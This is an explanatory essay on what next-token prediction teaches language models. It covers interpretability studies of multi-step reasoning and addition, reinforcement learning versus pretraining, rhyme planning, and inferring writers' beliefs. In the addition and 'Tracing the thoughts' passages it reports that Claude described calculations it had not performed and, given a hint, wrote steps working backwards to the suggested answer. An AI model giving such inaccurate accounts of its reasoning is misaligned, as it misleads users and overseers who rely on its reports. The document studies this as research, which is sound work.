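This holds as long as the country adds no information about the climate once the city is known. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France and divides the other 0.05 among other cities. It gives "oceanic" a probability of 0.9 for the climate of Paris and an average of 0.3 for the other cities. The probability of "oceanic" is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.87. If the model had never learned to connect France with the climate of its capital, it might instead use the overall share of cities with oceanic climates, say 0.3. The two steps reduce the loss on the right answer from 1.20 to 0.14.

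In practice, a model writes down one capital instead of adding up all the possibilities. That capital becomes part of the context the model uses to predict the climate. If the city is wrong, the climate prediction starts from a false premise. Averaging over several attempts approximates the sum.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They built networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables directly affected others. They trained small transformers on texts that each listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood of the network. Certain pairs never appeared in the same text. The researchers had each model predict one member of such a pair from the other, either immediately or after writing out the values of any variables it selected.

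The models were much more accurate when they wrote down other variables first. In 70 per cent of cases, the variables they chose accounted for the whole connection between the two variables in question. The models could choose useful steps without being trained to because they had learned which variables tend to appear together, and in this data those were also the ones that affected each other.

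The benefit depended on that match. When the texts grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models couldn't learn reliable steps to chain together. When each text listed almost all the variables, writing some of them down before answering made little difference. Intermediate steps were also unnecessary for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, because the models could already predict one from the other almost perfectly.

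A model trained on small neighbourhoods also learned efficiently. When it used intermediate steps, it came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model trained on complete lists, which included the pairs in the test, needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy without intermediate steps.

These artificial worlds contain only simple facts, and Prystawski and colleagues note that people also reason with abstract principles. Real training text also includes worked solutions that show which steps to take. Writing steps down also lets a transformer do more computation. It has a fixed number of layers to compute each token, but once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result as input and apply all its layers again to the next step.

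### Two steps within one prediction

A model can sometimes combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas.

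To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then traced how the active features affected each other and the output. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

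Because this analysis describes the second network, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this, since Dallas was still in the text. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it continue with something that wasn't a capital.

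The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence that a model can reason in two steps internally, but not that it usually does.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A large model could memorise all 10,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead works along two paths at once. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. It uses a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and gives 5 as the last digit of the answer. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

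The second path works like the table of single-digit sums that children memorise, which has only 100 entries. The entry for 6 + 9 applies to every pair of numbers ending in those digits, so a training update on 36 + 59 also helps with 16 + 79.

Much of the model's practice at addition probably comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic but where adding lowers the loss. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next thing to predict was the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same feature helped to predict the minute at which an observation ended.

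When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the computation they had traced. The training task can account for both the explanation and the computation. Text contains many explanations of addition, nearly all of them about carrying, so a model that predicts text learns to produce such explanations. But to predict the sum without writing any steps, it has to learn a method that works within its layers, which no text describes.

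The same gap can appear in reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the cosine of a large number. Claude's response described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they supplied a hint, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the suggested answer. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones.

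Other models also seem to break addition into parts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, with separate mechanisms probably handling the carrying. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks, looked for a variable that records whether to carry. A candidate appeared in the middle layers, but the search failed completely on examples where the carry no longer determined the tens digit of the answer, so the candidate was probably the tens digit itself. The model may still have a carry variable, but the failure is a reason not to assume that a network adds the way people are taught to.

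Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished assistant, so post-training could have helped form these circuits. GPT-J, an older base model, avoids this complication. According to the research institute IAIFI, it gets 80.5 per cent of two-digit additions right, and researchers found numbers arranged along helices in three different architectures. Prediction alone can therefore teach a model to add, though not reliably.

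Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later switch to a general method, a change known as grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. The network usually becomes simpler as it switches, as if it had replaced a long list of examples with a shorter rule. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can also combine the two approaches, recalling easy sums from memory and using a more explicit procedure for harder ones.

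### What reinforcement learning adds

The strongest recent results in mathematics and programming come from models trained further with reinforcement learning, so next-token prediction doesn't fully explain them. Researchers disagree about how much it contributes. Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might make the model more likely to use ways it had already learned in pretraining.

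In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The following invented example with two problems shows why k matters.

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
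|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Reinforcement learning makes this model far better on the first attempt, but with 128 attempts the original model solves more problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts at each than the same model did after reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

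With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

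This result is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model writes. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it each time, the chance that any attempt earns a reward is less than 1 per cent. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems that the model already sometimes solves.

The result is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could do in principle. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could write any solution given enough attempts, and the comparison depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues regard 128 or 1,024 as realistic, but a user who can't check the answers has little use for one correct solution among 128. Their programming and image models had also had some post-training before the comparison, so only the mathematics results compare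 reinforcement learning directly with pretraining. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easier to harder. This could get around the shortage of rewards, because training on easier problems may raise a model's chance of solving a hard one from, say, one in a thousand to one in ten, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues observed would come from the training methods they tested, not from reinforcement learning itself.

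Yue and colleagues found one method, distillation, that let a model solve problems its base model could not. In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Next-token prediction can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve if the text contains the right worked solutions. In their example, though, the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning.

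### Rewarding reasoning before each prediction

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two kinds of training in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They had a model with 14 billion parameters write out its reasoning before predicting how a text continues. The model made eight attempts at each position, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the text and 0 if it didn't. The training text was 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions. Because most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, they trained the model only at positions where a smaller model was uncertain.

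| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The table gives the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. At first, reasoning made its predictions much worse, probably in part because the model had never learned to reason about what word comes next. After training, predictions made with reasoning were three to four percentage points more accurate than direct ones. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, also rose from 68.9 to 71.1 per cent.

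Dong and colleagues also continued to train the original model on the same text in the usual way, without reasoning. Its score on a separate set of mathematics problems fell from 51.2 to 10.7 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 13.0. The model trained to reason before predicting scored 56.3. Further training on next-token prediction can therefore damage a model's existing ability to reason, even when the text is full of worked solutions.

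The experiment doesn't show that this method could replace pretraining, because it used only mathematical text and started with a model that distillation had already taught to reason. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the model may write thousands of tokens to predict one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, teaches a model to divide its probability evenly between two equally likely words, but a reward for matching the text doesn't, because always guessing the same one earns just as much on average. *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction, but does so during pretraining and works with any text, including ordinary web pages.

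### When the right answer is unlikely text

A model trained to predict text tends to be more accurate when the right answer is also a likely piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued this using tasks such as rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet. The language models of the time decoded ordinary sentences more accurately than strange ones, even though the rule is the same for both.

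For example, suppose a model's attempt at decoding a word favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. Combining the evidence this way is often right for predicting human writing, because typing errors and unclear passages usually do stand for something ordinary. It makes errors more likely when a task has an exact answer that is unusual.

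Reasoning step by step should reduce the problem, because decoding one letter at a time gives a model stronger evidence to weigh against which text is likely. Reinforcement learning should help too, since it rewards correct answers even when they are unlikely text. In 2024, the same research group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models overall, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. Developers have since released several generations of reasoning models, so this result is only weak evidence about current ones.

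## Rhyming verse: choosing a word before writing the line that leads to it

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first line and make sense at the end of the second. A model that writes one token at a time could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it gets to the end of the line. Or it could plan, choosing a rhyme first and then writing a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation when they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with the method they had used for the capital of Texas.

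Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem, the model's prediction for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the newline.

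The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme. They promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different structure and leads naturally to "habit". If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, suppressing "rabbit" should not have changed the middle.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the intervention overrode the rhyme. The better evidence for planning is that the rest of the line fits the new ending, because activating a word strongly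 enough might make a model produce it in almost any text.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The second network they used to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not always plan. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they don't have access to its activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku has also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that it learned to plan from predicting text.

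### Rhymes in open models

Models with public parameters avoid both problems, but researchers first need a test for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if something in its activations causes it to produce a particular word or idea later and also causes it to write words beforehand that prepare for it. Being able to read a future token from the activations is not enough. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several of its next numbers, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

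Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of lines with each rhyme and subtracted one average from the other. They added 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

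Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in two of the models that were worst at rhyming. On its own, this is weak evidence of planning. Steering at "wing" may make the model process the line as if it had ended in a different sound, and even a model that didn't plan ahead would then choose a different rhyme.

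In a second test, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the second lines the models had written and asked each model to complete them without seeing the first line. If the earlier words led towards a rhyme, the model should still often produce a word with that sound. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to theirs. The models included base versions, so pretraining can teach a model to write towards a rhyme. Instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher.

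Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and steering made the larger models end on the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the words before the rhyme didn't seem to help a model reach it. With the steering still on, a model was about as likely to end on the new rhyme when it completed a line written for the old one as when it wrote the whole line itself. Near the end of the line, the larger models instead retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

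The two studies may disagree because they tested the lines differently. When Maar and colleagues removed the first line, the second line was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during the test, which could hide a smaller contribution from the line itself. They also found a few features for specific words, such as "night", that became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". These look like plans for a phrase rather than a whole line.

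The evidence for planning was clearer when a model had to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" to suit the noun that follows. Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it more likely.

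Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing the loss. Teacher forcing may also reduce the benefit of planning. A model that fails to predict "an" in training still receives it as input before predicting "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the noun harder to predict. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words, might reward planning more.

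### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned words were active at the newline. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on a first line with a different rhyme, then copied the activations at one token and layer from that run into the original run.

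Copying the newline's activations changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions in Gemma-3-27B (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though the rhyme was readable at the newline. In its early layers, Gemma also relied on that word, but around layer 30 it moved the information to the newline. Five attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, could account for about 90 per cent of the newline's effect.

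Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain the difference, because it worked well in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but not in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Smaller models don't seem to use the newline either. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin replaced everything the models had computed at the newline with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin also activated a feature for a particular word at the newline. In 703 of 720 lines, the model began the line with that word, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

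Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the Claude result. The models were much smaller, and the search picked out features that directly promote a word, so it could have missed a plan in another form. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Unlike in Claude, suppressing the features for "habit" didn't change the words before it.

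A model may be planning a rhyme even if researchers find no sign of it at the newline, because the model can look back at the first line's last word while writing the second. It could use that word's sound to choose words throughout the second line without copying the sound to the newline. This would explain why Maar and colleagues found lines that led towards their rhymes even in models where steering at the newline barely worked. But they steered towards a sound, not a particular word, so the evidence that a model chooses a word before it starts the line still comes mainly from Claude.

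### Two explanations of look-ahead

A model in training is scored only on the next token, yet its activations often contain information about tokens further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the model prepares for later tokens, and which also helped the Othello model learn the game. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful for later tokens too.

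To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues introduced myopic training, which Rofin and colleagues later used to block pre-caching. The full gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

where ∇ᵢℓⱼ describes how the computation at position i should change to reduce the loss at position j. In a text with three predictions, the computation at the first position can affect all three losses. The second can affect two losses and the third only its own, which makes six terms in total. Myopic training keeps only the three terms in which i and j are the same.

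If myopic training gives nearly the same loss as normal training, the model didn't need to prepare for later tokens, but a large gap means it did. The test can't rule out circuit sharing, though, because a myopic model still uses the same parameters at every position.

Wu and colleagues first tried this on a task designed to require preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, it only has to repeat the number. If the switch is on, it has to add up a sine function of the previous ten numbers:

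y = Σ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to 10

This is much easier if the model calculates each sine when the number arrives, even though the sine doesn't help with the prediction at that point. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, the normally trained model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, while always answering zero would give 1.26. The normally trained model learned to calculate the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time and about 90 per cent of the sines were never needed.

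The result was different for language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 64-token passages from a web search dataset.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Reading earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94 per cent of that reduction. Most of what this small model gained from context therefore didn't depend on preparing for later tokens. Preparing for them also did little harm to its prediction of the next token. A model that only had to predict the next token, using a normally trained model's activations for earlier positions, had a loss of 3.26.

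The balance may differ in other models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew. These models had been pretrained normally, so some of the gap could come from disrupting what they had learned. Size isn't the only factor, since the very small models that Rofin and colleagues trained on children's stories lost about six times as much from myopic training as GPT-2 did.

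### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues tested the two explanations on Gemma 2, the model in which they had looked for features with delayed effects. For each feature they removed, they calculated

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later ones by a total of 0.06 has a Q of 3. The researchers then fitted linear maps that used the activations to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching were the main source of look-ahead, these should have been the features with a high Q.

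The correlation was negative at every distance, so features with a high Q contributed less to look-ahead. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, the maps show which information about later tokens is easiest to read from the activations, not how the model uses it. Q also describes the finished model, so it can't be used to identify which training signal produced a feature.

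The result is compatible with the verse experiments, which concern a different kind of look-ahead. Rofin and colleagues looked for general patterns across ordinary text, where a writer is rarely committed to a particular word several tokens in advance. On such text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the newline, and their probes could predict it far better. A few features for planning rhymes could exist in a model without affecting the overall correlation.

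A model can also learn to plan because planning helps it predict the next token. Poets choose words that lead to a rhyme, so the rhyme a poet has in mind affects the whole line before it appears in the text. Suppose a poet has written "His hunger was" and is equally likely to end the line with "rabbit" or "habit". If the next word is "like" 40 per cent of the time when the line will end with "rabbit" and 2 per cent when it will end with "habit", a model that considers both rhymes gives "like" a probability of 0.21. A model that ignores the rhyme might give it 0.05. If the poet then writes "like", considering the rhymes reduces the loss from 3.00 to 1.56. Similarly, anticipating "accountant" helps a model predict the "an" before it.

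This can't be the whole explanation for Claude, because the next word after the newline is "His", and activating "rabbit" probably does little to help predict it. Claude may have learned to activate "rabbit" at the newline through pre-caching, because doing so helps it predict later words in the line. Or it may have learned to work out likely rhymes in the middle of a line, where they help predict the next word, with circuit sharing then causing the same computation at the newline. None of these studies traced the training signal behind the rhyme features, so either explanation is possible.

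## Reviews, an encyclopedia and false-belief stories: inferring what writers intend and believe

A poet's plan to end a line with "rabbit" becomes visible a few words later, but most of what writers intend and believe never appears in their text. A reviewer may want to discourage people from buying a product without saying so directly, and a novelist may want readers to suspect the wrong person. If Sutskever is right, a model can learn to infer these intentions and beliefs because they affect which words come next. Some linguists think a model could never learn to do this from text alone.

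### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the link between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker is using the expression to achieve. Understanding an expression means working out that intent. A language model trains only on expressions, so they argue that it cannot learn the link from any amount of text.

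Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same problem, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

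Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, apply the argument to text written by language models. They say this text has no communicative intent or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, and that it seems coherent only because people automatically interpret language as though someone meant something by it. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

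Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make two separate points. First, the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This is true of any system that has only ever received text, however well it predicts. Second, they argue that the octopus's predictions must eventually fail, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

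That second point is much less secure, because a predictor can do more than memorise. The Othello network never saw a board, but it predicted legal moves in games that weren't in its training data. The octopus could learn that certain messages come from someone in danger who needs short, practical advice, and that people in such messages use sticks to keep animals away. Today's assistants can give sensible answers to the bear question, though partly because of post-training.

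Bender and Koller also accept that some text contains evidence about what it means. Code on the internet comes with unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, so a learner that could recognise them might learn what the code does. Ordinary text has looser equivalents, such as a request followed by an account of what someone did about it.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired translations. They write that if these models became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that reading, good performance can't settle whether a model understands. Researchers can still test whether a model represents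 something about the writer's intentions and whether it uses this to predict the text.

### A coherent author behind each document

Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that documents on the web contradict each other, so a model that learned from all of them could not hold one consistent set of beliefs. But most individual documents are reasonably consistent, because each was written by someone with particular beliefs and goals. Inferring what kind of author wrote the beginning of a document therefore helps a model predict the rest.

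His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The model does better by predicting what someone with this belief would say next than by relying on what most people say about rutabagas, because few writers hold that belief.

Andreas describes how people produce text as a chain. Authors have beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. These lead to an intention I to communicate something, which they carry out with an utterance U. The probability of a text is then

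P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I)

where the sum runs over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a customer believes that a kettle leaks and wants to save other people money. She decides to warn them, and writes "Don't buy this". The training text contains only her words, so a predictor has to work backwards from the words to the likely intention, and then forwards to what she will write next.

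Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer, or of people in the text. He also claims that these representations affect the model's predictions, much as a person's state of mind affects what they write. He doesn't claim that the model itself believes or wants anything. He notes that this chain from state of mind to text is a simplification, since it leaves out emotions, for example, and some text has no particular intention behind it.

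### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

To show how this could work, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements and type B authors another. Type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who fills it with statements they believe, and nothing in the article identifies the author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them.

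An ideal reader can infer the author with Bayes' rule. Suppose the two sets are the same size and have no statements in common, and that authors choose statements at random. A type A author always picks from set A, while a type O author does so half the time. If an article begins with statements from set A only, the reader's beliefs change as follows:

| Statements so far, all from set A | Belief that the author is type A | Chance that the next statement is from set A |
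|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A predictor that ignored the author would stay at 0.50. After five statements, inferring the author reduces the loss on another statement from set A by 0.68, so the training task rewards this inference.

The network learned to do this. A linear probe could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article it had not seen. If each token is one statement, an ideal reader could do no better under the assumptions above, because about one type O author in 16 happens to pick all five statements from the same set, and no reader could tell such an author from a type A or type B one.

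Andreas then tested whether the author type affected what the network wrote. He averaged the network's internal state over articles by type A authors and used this average as the starting state for new text. The network then produced type A statements 89 per cent of the time. Without this intervention, 31 per cent of its articles were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with type B, and 36 per cent only with type O.

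The experiment shows that a network can infer an unlabelled cause of a whole document and use it to write. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because nothing in the data distinguishes a belief from a topic. If the two sets had been facts about cats and ships, the training data would have had the same structure and the network would have learned in the same way. To show that a model represents a belief, researchers need cases where holding a belief has consequences that writing about a subject does not.

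Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, a language model answered about 38 per cent of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had considered them carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

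So the model could give more true answers than it normally did, and a description of the author affected whether it did. This fits Andreas's account, since careful professors and conspiracy theorists write different things. But the model could also have learned that a formal style tends to go with textbook answers, without representing anyone's desire to tell the truth. Even at its best, it got 42 per cent of the questions wrong.

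### One number for the tone of a review

Product reviews are a natural version of the encyclopedia. Customers disagree about whether a product is good, but each review usually has a consistent attitude. Reviews also come with ratings, which give researchers a separate record of that attitude.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the ratings. The network read one byte at a time, usually a single character, and predicted the next. It summarised what it had read so far in 4,096 numbers, each produced by one unit.

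When the researchers used these numbers to classify reviews as positive or negative, they found that the classifier relied almost entirely on a single unit. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.3 per cent of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for all 4,096 units together. The unit became known as the sentiment neuron. In OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the research team wrote that they were "very surprised" to find it.

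The researchers then fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews. One review written at the positive value began "Best hammock ever!", and one written at the negative value described "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

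Radford and colleagues suggest that predicting characters produced such a unit because sentiment affects so much of a review's text and is therefore useful for predicting it. Suppose a review has reached the words "I would", which happy customers follow with "recommend" 30 per cent of the time and unhappy ones 2 per cent. If both kinds of customer were equally common, a model that did not distinguish them would give "recommend" a probability of 0.16. When a happy customer wrote "recommend", using the sentiment would reduce the loss on that word from 1.83 to 1.20, and similar choices occur throughout the review.

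The network learned only what helped it predict its training text. It did less well on Yelp reviews of businesses, where service and atmosphere matter, and poorly at comparing the meanings of picture captions. Radford and colleagues point out that a model trained on romance and fantasy novels would be unlikely to learn to recognize the exact sentiment of a product review.

A follow-up study, Donnelly and Roegiest's *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that the network had spread information about sentiment over many units, not just the sentiment neuron. When they removed that neuron from the classifier's input, accuracy on four sets of reviews changed by less than 0.7 percentage points, and on one set it went up slightly. On that same set, a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. These results don't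 contradict the generation experiment, because Donnelly and Roegiest didn't remove the neuron from the network while it was predicting text.

They also found that the network's final state depended heavily on the last words of its input. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every short film review in a dataset reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92 to 52 per cent. A person who read a long complaint followed by "Wonderful" would probably take the last word as sarcasm.

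The network does more than react to individual words. It seems to keep a running estimate of the text's tone. OpenAI's post describes how the unit's value changed during the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value dropped after "lost", then dropped by a larger amount at the end of the sentence, even though "in the film" is neutral. Tone is related to what the reviewer intends, but it is not the same thing. If a reviewer lists minor complaints before praising a product, the tone changes even though the reviewer's opinion stays the same.

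### What the professor was thinking

Tone affects almost every sentence of a review, but a specific thought may affect only a few words, and a reader predicting those words has to work out the thought before seeing them. An example comes from *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A physics student interviews a professor, who considers a question in silence and then answers. The transcript contains only the question and the answer.

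The page argues that to predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how they will apply that knowledge. A model that could do this for an idea that had never appeared in any text before would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

The last step is correct for a model that predicts that well. But a model can also predict fairly well from cruder patterns, as with the culprit in the detective novel. Suppose the student asks why stars at the edge of a galaxy move faster than its visible matter can explain. A model can predict from other interviews that the professor will sound patient and begin with something like "That's a good question". It may also have read dozens of articles that answer this question with "dark matter". And with teacher forcing, once the professor has said that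 galaxies contain matter we can't see, the rest of the explanation is much easier to predict.

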